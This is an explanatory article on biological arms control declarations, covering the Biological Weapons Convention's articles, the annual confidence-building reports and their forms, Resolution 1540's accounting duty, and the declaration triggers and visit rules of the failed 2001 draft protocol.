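# Declaration and inventory regimes in biological arms control

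## The Biological Weapons Convention and the purpose of declarations

Declaration and inventory regimes in biological arms control are the rules under which governments and laboratories report or keep count of dangerous biological materials and the places that handle them. The central treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, and the BWC extended the ban to developing, producing and stockpiling them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

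The BWC has 189 parties, including Kiribati, which became the latest in May 2025, and four more states, including Egypt and Syria, have signed but not ratified it (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, 2025). The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a UN office in Geneva, makes up most of the treaty's permanent administration. It supports meetings and handles the exchange of reports, and in 2022 the parties decided to enlarge it from three staff members to four. It has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which receives declarations and sends inspectors to chemical plants.

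### What the articles require

Article I, the central prohibition, bars parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons in any circumstances. The article omits the word "use", but the parties reaffirmed at their 1996 review conference that use is also a violation, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction) records. Article II required each party to destroy its existing biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids parties to transfer such weapons or to help, encourage or induce anyone else to acquire them. Article IV requires each party to take whatever national measures are necessary to prevent the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

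Two articles deal with suspected breaches. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises. Article VI lets any party ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and requires all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so an inquiry into one of them or a close ally is hard to imagine.

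Under Article X, the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and they have a right to take part in it. The treaty that bans biological weapons therefore also encourages states to share the organisms and skills from which someone could make them. Controls on transfers were still among the most contested subjects at talks on strengthening the convention in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

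None of these articles obliges a state to tell the others what it holds. Article II required states to destroy or divert their weapons, but it set no general requirement to state what had existed, in what amount or where. The parties have since agreed to exchange annual confidence-building reports, as a political commitment rather than a treaty obligation. Negotiations on binding declarations failed in 2001. A working group is now preparing recommendations on verification and other subjects for the review conference due in 2027.

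### The general purpose criterion

Article I covers biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, when the kind and amount held have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The article does not list forbidden organisms. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) describes the criterion as an intent-based definition of a biological weapon.

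Suppose a public health institute and a military unit each keep 100 vials of the same strain of a disease-causing bacterium. The institute keeps its vials to test a new vaccine, and the military unit keeps its vials as the starting stock for a weapon. A microscope would show no difference between them, but under Article I the institute's vials are lawful and the military unit's are a violation, even if the unit never builds a weapon.

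The type and quantity of an agent matter because outsiders can observe them and use them as evidence of its purpose. If an institute holds 10,000 vials for a vaccine study that needs about 100, the other 9,900 need a separate justification. There may be a good one, such as a national reserve for diagnostic tests, but if there is none, Article I prohibits holding the surplus.

A simple list of banned items would either outlaw the vaccine study, if it included this bacterium, or permit the military unit's stock, if it didn't. The list would also become outdated. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) applies the criterion to gene drives (genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population), the speculative idea of mirror biology, and pathogens designed with AI. The treaty covers all of these when the purpose is hostile, although no drafter in 1972 could have listed them.

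Lists still have a narrower use. A ministry that wants laboratories to report to it needs a declaration trigger, a feature that officials can recognise without having to judge intent, such as work with a named organism or a certain level of containment. The chemical treaty works partly in this way. Its negotiators could not keep track of every chemical that might go into a weapon, so they sorted the problem chemicals into three schedules, each with a different level of verification, as *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) explains. (The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, or UNIDIR, produced this handbook with VERTIC, a London research centre on verification.) If an organism is not on a list used as a trigger, nobody has to report it, but whether a given stock of it is legal still depends on the purpose.

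The criterion makes the BWC harder to verify. UNIDIR observes that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a numerical limit, because the existence of the forbidden thing is itself a violation. That reasoning encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987 instead of capping them. The BWC is also a complete ban, but it gets little of this benefit, because an inspector who found the 100 vials would have found something that fits either programme. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) said of dual-use items in general, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, that attempts to break the rules "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit".

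### Five terms that people confuse

Treaties and writers on arms control use the vocabulary loosely. UNIDIR notes that even "declaration", "data exchange" and "notification" have no universally agreed definitions. The example of the vaccine institute can help distinguish five common terms.

The institute's **inventory** is its own itemised record of which organisms it holds, how many vials there are, which freezer they are in and who is responsible for them. The institute uses it first to keep track of its own stock. When a vial goes missing, the record no longer matches the freezer's contents, and the person in charge has a discrepancy to investigate.

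A **register** is a list kept by an authority. A health ministry, for example, might keep a register of all laboratories that it has licensed or that have notified it of work with dangerous organisms. Each entry records that the laboratory exists and who is responsible for it, but need not include how many vials it holds.

A **declaration** is a statement, in an agreed format, of what a state or organisation holds or does. A government might compile one from its register and send it to other governments. Declarations can be legally binding or voluntary, and readers need to know which kind they are reading to judge how far to rely on it.

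**Transparency** means making activities visible to others, whether or not anyone checks them. The institute increases transparency when it publishes its research or admits visitors. **Verification** means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. UNIDIR and the United Nations panel define it in nearly the same way. The information can come from declarations, satellite images, interviews or an inspector's samples.

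Transparency and verification can each exist without the other, though they are the concepts people most often confuse, perhaps because both involve openness. A government can publish a detailed, seemingly candid account of its laboratories that no one tests against evidence. Verification sometimes depends on secrecy. UNIDIR points out that companies will admit inspectors only if their commercial information stays confidential, and some treaties let the host cover equipment or switch off computers that have no bearing on compliance. The public may therefore learn almost nothing from an inspection that settled the question of compliance for the treaty's members.

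### What a declaration can do

Arms controllers value declarations highly, even though each is only a statement by an interested party. A declaration can serve four purposes, and not all of them depend on the statement being true.

One purpose of declarations is to fix a baseline. UNIDIR gives the example of a troop agreement in which a state declares 35,000 soldiers and agrees to cut that number by 10 per cent a year. Twelve months later, its figure should be 31,500. Under some treaties, the other parties accept the opening figure as given, while others allow them to negotiate it or provide for inspectors to confirm it. The BWC never had an opening figure. If a state says today that it destroyed its whole stockpile in the 1970s, the treaty provides no number from that time to compare with anything found later. Baselines are weaker in biology in any case, because one vial of bacteria can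 be grown into many.

A declaration also makes a lie attributable, because it puts a government's claims on record, where later evidence can contradict them. If the agreed format covers every laboratory above a certain containment level and a ministry declares three, it would have to explain the discovery of a fourth. This is valuable under the general purpose criterion because an omission is far easier to demonstrate than a hostile intention, although demonstrating the first does not prove the second. The United Nations panel distinguishes deliberate non-compliance from the inadvertent kind, in which a state misreads its obligations or does not fully know them, so a missing laboratory shows that the return was wrong but not that anyone lied. A false declaration is itself a breach where declarations are binding, while a false voluntary report damages a government's credibility but breaks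 no duty to report.

Where a treaty has inspectors, they use declarations to decide where to go and what to expect there. UNIDIR judges that combining declarations, data analysis and random inspections would be much cheaper than watching every chemical plant in the world continuously, and effective enough. Because a cheating state will leave the incriminating site off its list, several treaties also provide for challenge inspections, which a party can request on suspicion and which can reach undeclared sites. The United Nations panel cautioned that these inspections work only if someone can identify the right location, reach it before the evidence has gone and get enough access on arrival. The BWC has no inspectors, so its declarations mostly don't serve this purpose. At best, an Article VI investigation could begin from what the accused state had chosen to report.

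The last purpose of declarations is to reassure other states. Most states presumably have no biological weapons programme, and regular reporting gives them a way to demonstrate this. When the BWC's parties agreed on the annual exchange in 1986, their stated aim was to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Reassurance is also the purpose most open to abuse. UNIDIR warns that, in relatively rare cases, a violator may use the system to claim a "clean bill of health". How much a declaration should reassure other states depends on how likely a false one is to be detected, and that likelihood may be small if nobody checks the reports.

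### Resolution 1540 and the duty to account

The BWC's prohibitions bind states. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) to address the danger that terrorists and other non-state actors might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. As Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) sets out, the resolution does not authorise the use of force but is legally binding on all UN members. It therefore applies to states that have not joined the BWC, such as Israel.

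The resolution's first two operative paragraphs forbid states to support non-state actors who seek such weapons and require laws against those actors' activities. The third requires every state to set up domestic controls, including border controls, export controls and physical protection. Its sub-paragraph (a), the most relevant here, requires states to "develop and maintain appropriate effective measures to account for and secure such items" during production, use, storage and transport. This is arguably the nearest thing in international law to a universal duty to keep inventories of dangerous biological material.

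"Such items" include the weapons themselves, their means of delivery and "related materials". The Council defined related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, provided that a relevant treaty or arrangement covers them or a national control list includes them. Paragraph 6 calls on states to develop control lists where necessary, so the reach of the accounting duty depends partly on what each state lists. The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", which leaves states wide discretion over how laboratories count their vials.

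The resolution also does not require states to share their counts internationally. It set up a committee and called on states to report to it on the steps they had taken or intended to take, so the reports cover laws and controls rather than stocks. Even this was hard for some governments. The United Nations panel found that certain states were willing to carry out their obligations but lacked the capacity. Paragraph 5 makes explicit that the resolution does not alter any state's rights under the BWC. The vaccine institute may still hold its 100 vials for peaceful research, but its government must now have measures to account for them if the organism falls within the definition.

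For vials, the meaning of "account for" is fairly clear: if somebody removes one, the count in the freezer falls by one. But the Council's definition also covers technology, and some of what a weapon-maker might want is information, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen stored as text, a biological dataset, or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system). Anyone with access can copy these without removing the original, so the count stays the same. This raises the question of what a declaration, an inventory or a register can establish about such items.

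## The annual reports that states exchange under the Convention

Each year, every party to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) should send the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) a set of forms called a confidence-building measure (CBM) report, which the ISU makes available to the other parties. This is the parties' one regular way of telling each other about their laboratories. The second review conference agreed on the exchange in 1986, and experts drew up the first forms in 1987. These covered research centres and laboratories, abnormal outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the third review conference added biological defence programmes, legislation, past programmes and vaccine production.

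States still use more or less that system. The seventh review conference made minor edits in 2011 and dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, so the forms are now lettered A, B, C, E, F and G. Daniel Feakes, the head of the ISU, covered this history in an August 2025 briefing to the working group on strengthening the convention and said that nobody had changed the forms since 2011 (United Nations 2025, automatic transcript).

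### From the ministries to Geneva

A national contact point, which is an official or office that each party should designate under a 2006 decision, prepares each report. The contact point seldom has all the information, because the relevant activities are spread across several ministries, universities and private companies. One obstacle that countries described to the ISU, according to Feakes, is that many contact points have no legal power to make other agencies answer. A report may therefore omit a laboratory simply because its director didn't reply.

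*BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) found, from interviews with diplomats and other experts, that a country's first report takes far more work than later ones. For later reports, officials can update the previous year's text, though this presumably also carries old mistakes forward.

Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. A laboratory that opens in January 2025 therefore need not be reported until April 2026. States can also miss the deadline, and *How to submit*, a guidance page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), advises them that a late report is much better than none.

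Most governments email their report to the ISU as a PDF. They can also submit it through an online platform, which the ISU rebuilt in March 2024, or mail a paper copy, and they may write in any of the six official UN languages. A cover sheet, Form 0, lets a state mark each form "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". Marking a form "nothing new to declare" saves officials from repeating their answers, but readers then have to find those answers in an earlier report. The platform helps because it holds every report since 1987, more than 2,300 in all, and can machine-translate them into the other official languages.

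The government also chooses who may read its report. If it restricts the report, only other parties can open it, with a password. Otherwise anyone can read it on the ISU's website. The ISU distributes and counts the reports but does not check them, and there is no formal process for anyone else to check them or ask a government about them.

### What the six forms cover

Form A has two parts. In Part 1 a state lists its maximum-containment laboratories, which meet biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest of four grades of protection against the escape of organisms. For each laboratory it gives the name, address, operator, source of funding, size of the containment units and kinds of organism studied. A state with no such laboratory reports only the highest biosafety level it has. Part 2 covers biological defence (research on protection against biological weapons), which the BWC allows. A state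 with a defence programme describes the programme's aims, funding, contractors and main facilities, including their floor area and number of staff.

Form B covers outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that seem to depart from the normal pattern. Foreign governments may suspect that an unexplained cluster of a rare disease began with an accident at a secret laboratory. A prompt account from the affected country could reassure them, but an annual report is a slow way to provide it. Some of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that news of outbreaks now reaches everyone online long before the form does.

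On Form C, states describe how they encourage scientists to publish research related to the convention. Form E is a checklist of laws, regulations and other measures on subjects such as the ban on biological weapons, the import and export of organisms, and laboratory safety. Form G lists facilities that make human vaccines, their locations and the diseases the vaccines target. These facilities matter because a weapons programme could use some of the same equipment and skills.

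On Form F, the only form that covers past activities, a state reports any offensive or defensive research programme it has run since 1946. A state with a past weapons programme summarises whether it produced, stockpiled and destroyed agents, which is the closest the reports come to covering stocks. It need not give quantities, so even a complete and honest Form F would not supply the baseline figure for stocks that the BWC has always lacked.

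The forms cover places, programmes and events. None requires a count of vials or a list of strains with the amount of each, and a state could complete all six without consulting a laboratory inventory. This limits what a reader can conclude under the general purpose criterion, because the reports give the types of agent in general terms and the purpose in the government's own words, and omit the quantity.

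### What one report would reveal

A hypothetical country illustrates the gaps. It has no BSL-4 laboratory but has three sites of interest. The first is the vaccine institute from the earlier example, which keeps 100 vials of a dangerous bacterium for research in a BSL-3 laboratory. The second is a military defence laboratory with 40 staff and 500 square metres of laboratory space. The third is a private factory that makes a licensed vaccine for people.

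Form G lists the factory, its address and the disease its vaccine prevents. Part 2 of Form A lists the defence laboratory, with its staff, floor area, funding and a description of its research. Neither form names the institute, because it has no maximum-containment laboratory, isn't part of the defence programme and doesn't produce a licensed vaccine. The only indirect reference to it is the government's statement, in Part 1 of Form A, that the country's highest containment level is 3.

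Another government could still learn from this report that the country acknowledges a defence programme, where the work takes place and roughly how large it is. If next year's report listed 200 staff instead of 40 without explanation, the other government could ask about the increase under Article V.

The report would not help with the hardest case in biological arms control. If the military laboratory also kept 100 vials as the starting stock for a weapon, officials would have to lie only about the purpose, and the rest of its entry, from the floor area to the list of organisms, could be accurate.

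Changes in biology since the forms were designed have widened the gaps. Several people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed noted that scientists can do much high-consequence research at containment levels 2 and 3, in laboratories that the reports may never mention. They also observed that work which once required large-scale production now needs much less room, so floor area and staff numbers are less informative than they were in the 1980s. The reports could list all level 2 and level 3 laboratories as well, though this could be prohibitively difficult in a country with a large research sector. Some interviewees preferred descriptions of research programmes, whatever the containment level, to lists of buildings.

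### How many states take part

Shearer and colleagues record that 2021 was the first year in which more than half of the states parties submitted a report. The number of reports first passed 100 in 2023, when they count 104, excluding duplicates. (Some states file the same report in two languages, or in a public and a restricted version.) CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of the bulletins that the analyst Richard Guthrie writes from BWC meetings, gives a figure of 106 for 2023.

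States submitted a record 113 reports in 2024, covering about 60 per cent of the parties. They had submitted 108 in 2025 by 12 September, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected that year's total to exceed the 2024 record.

Other figures in the United Nations transcript also show rising participation. The number of states that met the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of parties that had never sent a report fell from 62 to 35, with nine parties sending their first in 2025. But only 63 states, a third of the membership, had reported in all six years. Perhaps the best use of these reports is to compare one year with the next, which requires an unbroken series.

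Feakes attributed the rise to more outreach by the ISU and greater interest among governments. Since 2022 the unit had held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties. States pay for most of this through voluntary contributions, and he warned that the progress could be reversed if the money stopped.

The totals also do not reflect what the reports contain. A state that ticks "nothing to declare" on most of the forms counts the same as one that describes a dozen defence laboratories in detail.

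### Who reads the reports

A report can reassure other governments only if they read it. The best evidence of whether they do is a poll that the ISU took at a workshop for national contact points in Geneva in late 2024. Roughly 90 states took part in the workshop, and about 60 people answered the poll. When asked whether they looked at other countries' reports, 29 per cent said never, 30 per cent hardly ever, 34 per cent sometimes and 7 per cent, or about four people, regularly.

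Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. Officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the convention probably take more interest in the reports than those who stay at home, so readership among contact points as a whole may be even lower. But the poll may also understate readership within governments, because contact points are mainly the people who write the reports, and the real readers may be analysts in a defence ministry or an intelligence service whom nobody polled. The platform's records, a rough check on readership, show more than 440 registered users from 126 parties in August 2025 and none from the other 63.

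Some 42 per cent of the poll's respondents had been writing the reports for only one or two years, and about half felt they needed at least some guidance. A third spent more than two weeks on the task, although few of their counterparts open the reports.

To investigate the reasons, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024 with 53 people from 24 countries. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The team let interviewees steer the conversation and promised not to attribute their remarks. Four team members then tagged the transcripts and notes with 73 thematic codes and examined the most common themes, along with some chosen in advance.

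According to the interviewees, governments see little value in the reports because many states don't submit them and nobody analyses those that do come in. Officials then find it hard to justify the effort of writing one, which keeps participation low. In small countries, the same few officials often also have to write reports on Resolution 1540 and the International Health Regulations. Rising participation since 2020 suggests that training and encouragement can help, but an increase in reports will not by itself lead more people to read them.

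Interviewees worried about accuracy as well. Some argued that, without a legal duty, governments share only what they want to share, and that they are unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything that others couldn't find elsewhere. Many errors are innocent, however. Countries differ over what counts as biological defence, translators render key terms differently, and officials make mistakes. A reader who notices a gap often can't tell which of these explains it, and there is no routine procedure for finding out. (Later cases in which reports proved false or incomplete belong with the methods that exposed them.)

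The interviewees thought people overlook what a state can learn from compiling its own report. Several delegations learned which laboratories their country had, whom to call there, and where its laws had gaps. If that is right, a report that no other government reads may still be worth writing, though for domestic administration rather than arms control.

Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that report regularly and only two were with states that rarely or never do, even though the researchers invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries. Most of what the study records about the reasons for not reporting therefore comes from states that do report. Feakes told delegates that the ISU had also received little explanation from the states that don't. He was one of the study's 53 interviewees, so his account and the study's are not fully independent.

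The people Shearer and colleagues interviewed generally thought that the reports contribute to their purpose, despite serious obstacles. Shearer and colleagues are more critical, and write that the reports have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Both judgements rest on impressions, because nobody has measured whether a government trusts another more after reading its report.

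### Whether states have to report

The treaty does not require states to report, and the parties disagree about what they promised. The 1986 conference declared that states "are to implement" the measures, which sounds like a commitment, but it added "on the basis of mutual co-operation", which makes reporting sound voluntary. Diplomats at the time called the measures "politically binding", but the disagreement continues.

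Shearer and colleagues found substantial support, including among delegations, both for the view that states have a duty to report and for the view that reporting is voluntary. Those who see a duty argue that a political commitment is still a commitment. They note that the parties adopted the measures by consensus at a review conference, the same way they decide on their annual financial contributions and meeting dates, which nobody treats as optional. Those who see reporting as voluntary reply that only a legal mandate can oblige a state to report. Later review conferences have "urged" or "called upon" parties to send reports, wording that fits the voluntary reading somewhat better. In practice the difference is small, because a state that sends nothing faces no penalty on either view.

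Some interviewees thought a legal duty to report would raise participation. Others would accept one only as part of a wider system that included verification, which the parties have argued over since the 1990s.

Feakes also told the delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed as tools for assessing compliance, which is another reason to read them with care. The official titles of Forms E, F and G all begin with the word "Declaration", and a CBM report is a declaration in the broad sense explained earlier, but Feakes was presumably using the word in the narrower sense common in arms control, for a binding statement that an inspectorate can test. In that sense he was right, and this is one of the few points on which the parties agree. Russia and Iran, which both want a binding verification system, made the same point in the debate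 that followed. So did Switzerland and Panama, which also suggested that some of the forms could one day become part of such a system.

### Public and restricted reports

Most reports are not public. In 2023 anyone could read 31 of the 104 reports that Shearer and colleagues counted, and in August 2025 the public share was 35 per cent.

The main argument for publishing the reports is that universities and non-governmental organisations could then do some of the analysis. They could, for example, compare a country's list of defence laboratories with its scientists' publications, but they can do so now for fewer than one party in five. Neither the ISU nor any other body under the convention has the task of analysing the reports, and most governments don't have the staff.

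Governments have reasons to keep their reports confidential. A full report lists in one place the addresses of a country's most sensitive laboratories and the organisms they study, which might help a thief choose a target or give a hostile government material for accusations. Officials may also write less if they expect the report to be public, and the other parties would then lose detail that they now receive in confidence.

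The strength of these reasons depends on what the restricted reports contain. If states mostly report things that outsiders could find elsewhere, as some of the interviewees believed, publication would do them little harm. As a compromise, Belgium and the United States each filed one version for the public and another for the parties in 2023. This protects the sensitive details but still gives outside analysts something to work on, and it doesn't seem to take much extra effort once a government has compiled the full report.

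### Proposals to change the system

Any reform faces a trade-off that Guthrie describes in the CBW Events bulletin. Shorter forms would attract more reports but might make each one less informative, while longer forms would do the reverse. The working group's proposals mostly try to avoid this trade-off by making the present forms easier to complete and leaving changes to their content for later.

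Japan has promoted step-by-step reporting, in which a country that has never reported begins with the forms for which it already has the information, perhaps only the checklist of laws, and adds others in later years. No rule stops a state from sending a partial report now. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated on 1 October 2025, endorses the approach as an interim measure on the way to complete reports. However, a country might stop after the first step, and the participation figures would not show this because they count reports, not forms.

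Under the draft, the ISU would also set up a training programme and an informal network of experts to help states with their reports. As Iran had asked, states would add information on their part in international assistance projects. More significantly, the ISU would compile factual information from the reports so that governments could see overall trends. At present it publishes only statistics on who has reported, as Switzerland complained in the August 2025 debate. Few officials read other states' reports, so a good summary might do more for the exchange than another dozen submissions. Iran wanted assurance that the ISU would not draw on open sources. This restriction would prevent the ISU from noticing when a report conflicts with the public record.

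The draft would have the 2027 review conference start a review of possible amendments and additions to the forms. The review would be open to all interested parties, and the parties would repeat it once in every five-year cycle. Iran had argued in August that this needed no new mechanism because updates already happened in practice, but the record since 2011 doesn't support that.

Russia has proposed the most contentious amendment, a new form within the defence part of Form A for military medical and biological activities that a state carries out in other countries. Russian delegates argue that such work poses a particular risk and that the states responsible currently report nothing about it. Russia has also proposed extending Form G to facilities that make animal vaccines.

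The first proposal would appear to fill a gap, since today's reports may contain little about a laboratory that one country's armed forces support in another. But several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the Russian proposals were politically motivated. In 2022 Russia had accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, which Washington denied. The interviewees feared that the new form would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation under Article X, and that poorer countries would suffer most because they depend more on foreign partners for their laboratories. One wanted the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive and the risk that someone would twist the answers into disinformation.

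Western and other states have also proposed supplementing the reports with voluntary transparency measures. In a transparency visit, a government invites foreign experts to tour a laboratory and talk to its staff. In a peer review, experts from other countries examine how the host applies the convention and discuss what they find. Both can give the guests an impression of a facility that no form conveys, and both allow follow-up questions. But the host decides which building to open, when and to whom. A successful visit therefore provides evidence about that building on that day, but little about sites the host chose not to show.

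The parties have long disagreed about whether these exercises distract from negotiating formal verification or offer a cheap way to test methods that a future verification system might use. The October 2025 draft is closer to the second view. It encourages states to consider such activities at their own expense, acknowledges that they do not replace verification, and would have the ISU keep a collection of lessons learned.

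By 2026 the arguments over Russia's form and over voluntary measures had become linked. At the February session delegates could not agree whether the text should list past proposals for changing the CBM forms. Listing proposals for voluntary measures had met strong opposition, and CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that some delegations wanted either both lists or neither. In August Russia pressed for wording under which the parties would consider existing proposals, including its own, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

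Peru, as mediator, offered a compromise paragraph that tried to balance the two sets of proposals. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study it. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, on the afternoon of 21 August, the last country to hesitate was Australia, whose small delegation had not been able to follow all the parallel talks. Australia withdrew its reservation before the meeting ended, and the chair declared the paragraph agreed. That provisionally completed the section on confidence-building. The parties can still withdraw their agreement to any part of the text unless they adopt the whole report, and the group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

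## Binding declarations: the 2001 draft protocol and the current talks

In 2001, states came closest to a legal duty to declare their biological facilities. Government experts had already studied which verification measures might work in biology, in an exercise called VEREX. In 1994, a special conference of the BWC's parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding agreement. The group's mandate called for measures that were reliable and covered all relevant facilities, but were also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024). These aims conflict, because inspectors will miss things if they aren't allowed to look closely.

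From 1997 the negotiators worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked every disputed passage. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, put the number of brackets at about 1,400 in the spring of 2001. On 30 March of that year the group's chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tabled his own 210-page version, which diplomats called the composite text. It replaced the brackets with compromises. Tóth said he meant it to make "all delegations unhappy", as a sign of balance. The composite text never became law, but it is still the best guide to what binding declarations in biology would involve.

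### What states would have had to declare

The negotiators first needed to agree on what counted as a "facility". The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999) contains three rival definitions, built from rooms, laboratories, buildings, boundaries and administrations, with many of the words in brackets. The choice matters because a rule for facilities larger than 100 square metres may cover a whole campus but none of the single rooms on it. Tóth settled the matter by using one definition for declarations and another for investigations.

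Delegations also disagreed about whether to define biological weapons. Russia wanted precise definitions, while others feared that any new wording would narrow Article I or create loopholes. The composite text used the wording of Article I, which kept the general purpose criterion intact. It included a list of agents and toxins, but only to help decide what states had to declare, and it made clear that unlisted organisms could also be relevant.

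Each state would have made two initial declarations within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The first would have covered any offensive programme between 1 January 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for that state. A general summary would have been enough for most of this period, but the state would have had to give more detail about the last ten years (1965 to 1975 for a founding member of the BWC), including the sites where agents had been stockpiled or turned into weapons. The second would have covered defensive programmes in the ten years before the protocol took effect.

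The choice of opening date was political. China preferred 17 June 1925, the date of the Geneva Protocol, and a period starting then would have included Japan's wartime programme. France preferred 1975. The closing date excluded any offensive programme that a state ran after joining the BWC, and therefore illegally, so this part of the protocol would not have required any government to admit a violation.

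The annual declarations, due by 30 April, were the core of the system. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, go through the triggers article by article:

| Site or activity | When a state would have declared it |
|---|---|
| Biological defence | A summary of the programme every year, plus facilities above certain sizes |
| Maximum containment (BSL-4) | Always |
| High containment (BSL-3) | If the working area exceeded 100 square metres and the site had made vaccines, done certain other production or genetically modified a listed agent or toxin |
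| Containment for plant pathogens | If the working area exceeded 100 square metres |
| Work with listed agents or toxins | If the work also involved certain production and recovery features, kinds of genetic engineering or uses of aerosols |
| Production | If the site made vaccines, microorganisms or biological control agents (organisms used against pests) in specified circumstances |

Several of these triggers combine a place or an organism with an activity, because either alone would cover too many facilities. Hospitals handle dangerous bacteria when they diagnose patients, and culture collections keep them for decades. One bracketed passage in the 1999 draft would have counted both diagnosis and maintaining culture collections as "work" with listed agents. Under the composite text, such work triggered a declaration only when combined with one of the specified activities. Pearson and colleagues,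 who strongly supported the protocol, thought the compromises sensibly excluded facilities of little relevance. But the compromises also allowed a laboratory to hold a stock of a listed organism for years without declaring it.

The rule for defence facilities was more complex and applied to sites that studied how organisms cause disease, how severe that disease is, how toxins act or how organisms behave in the air. A state had to declare every such site with more than 15 staff, or with 15 person-years of work. If it had fewer than ten of these sites, it could instead declare enough of the largest to cover 80 per cent of the total effort. For example, if a country's defence research took 100 person-years, divided among five laboratories as 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10, it could have declared only the two largest and one of the others. A fallback rule with a threshold of two staff or two person-years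 covered small facilities in countries that met neither condition.

This formula was a response to countries with large defence programmes, above all the United States, that wanted to limit what they disclosed. Other states replied that everything in biological defence should be declarable, since permitted and prohibited work are hardest to tell apart there. Some feared that the formula would treat large and small programmes unequally.

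The hypothetical country with three sites shows how much the protocol would have added to the annual confidence-building reports. The country would have had to declare its military laboratory, which has 40 staff, and very probably its vaccine factory. The vaccine institute, which never appears in those reports, would have been a less certain case. The country would have had to declare it if its BSL-3 area measured 150 square metres and its scientists genetically modified a listed bacterium there, but might not have had to if the area measured 80 square metres and the scientists only tested a vaccine. The 100 vials in the freezer would not have affected this requirement.

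### Why quantities came only in ranges

Only the defence facilities would have reported how much material they held. For each declared site, the government would have given the total amount of biological materials present during the previous year as a range. For example, the military laboratory might have reported "between 100 and 1,000 vials" (an invented range).

Pearson and colleagues record that delegations had argued about quantities since VEREX. As a compromise, the composite text called its figures "transparency thresholds" and used them only for reporting. The likely reason is that a legal ceiling would have undermined Article I. A state could have claimed that any amount below the ceiling was allowed, when keeping even one vial for a weapon is a violation.

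An exact figure could also have become outdated within days, without anyone hiding anything, because laboratories constantly grow, divide and discard cultures. A range allows for this and reveals less about a country's defences. Extending the duty to industry would have involved commercial secrets, and American biotechnology companies in particular worried about their proprietary strains.

However, the ranges were so coarse that the military laboratory could have gone from 150 vials to 900 and reported the same band both times. This was still the closest the protocol came to laboratory inventories, since a director cannot honestly choose a band without some kind of count.

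### Visits and penalties

The protocol would have created an organisation with a technical secretariat to analyse the declarations and send teams on at most 120 visits a year. Between 60 and 90 would have been random visits to declared facilities, and between 6 and 30 would have been voluntary visits to help governments with their declarations. Visits to clear up doubts about a declaration would also have counted towards the 120.

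Other limits would have spread the random visits among states and facilities. No state would have received more than seven a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Every state that declared facilities would have received at least two in five years. Beyond that, a state's chance of a visit would have risen with the number of facilities it declared. If 100 states had declared facilities, the guaranteed minimum would have taken 40 visits a year, leaving between 20 and 50 for the countries with the most laboratories.

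The host would have decided how much of a facility the visitors saw. If it refused them access to a room, they could not have commented on the refusal in their report, which frustrated several delegations. The stated purpose of the visits was to increase confidence that declarations were "consistent" with a site's activities. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway also wanted the visits to make declarations more accurate, which would have been more demanding.

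A separate procedure dealt with doubts about a particular declaration. The state had 30 days to answer in writing, and consultations followed if the answer did not settle the matter. The organisation's director-general could then suggest that the state offer a visit. If the state did not offer one within 21 days, the matter went to an executive council of 51 states, which could order a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The procedure was weaker for a facility that a state had not declared at all, because the accused government could choose ordinary bilateral consultations instead. Western delegations considered mandatory clarification visits the most important activity in the protocol, while China, Iran and others thought them unnecessary.

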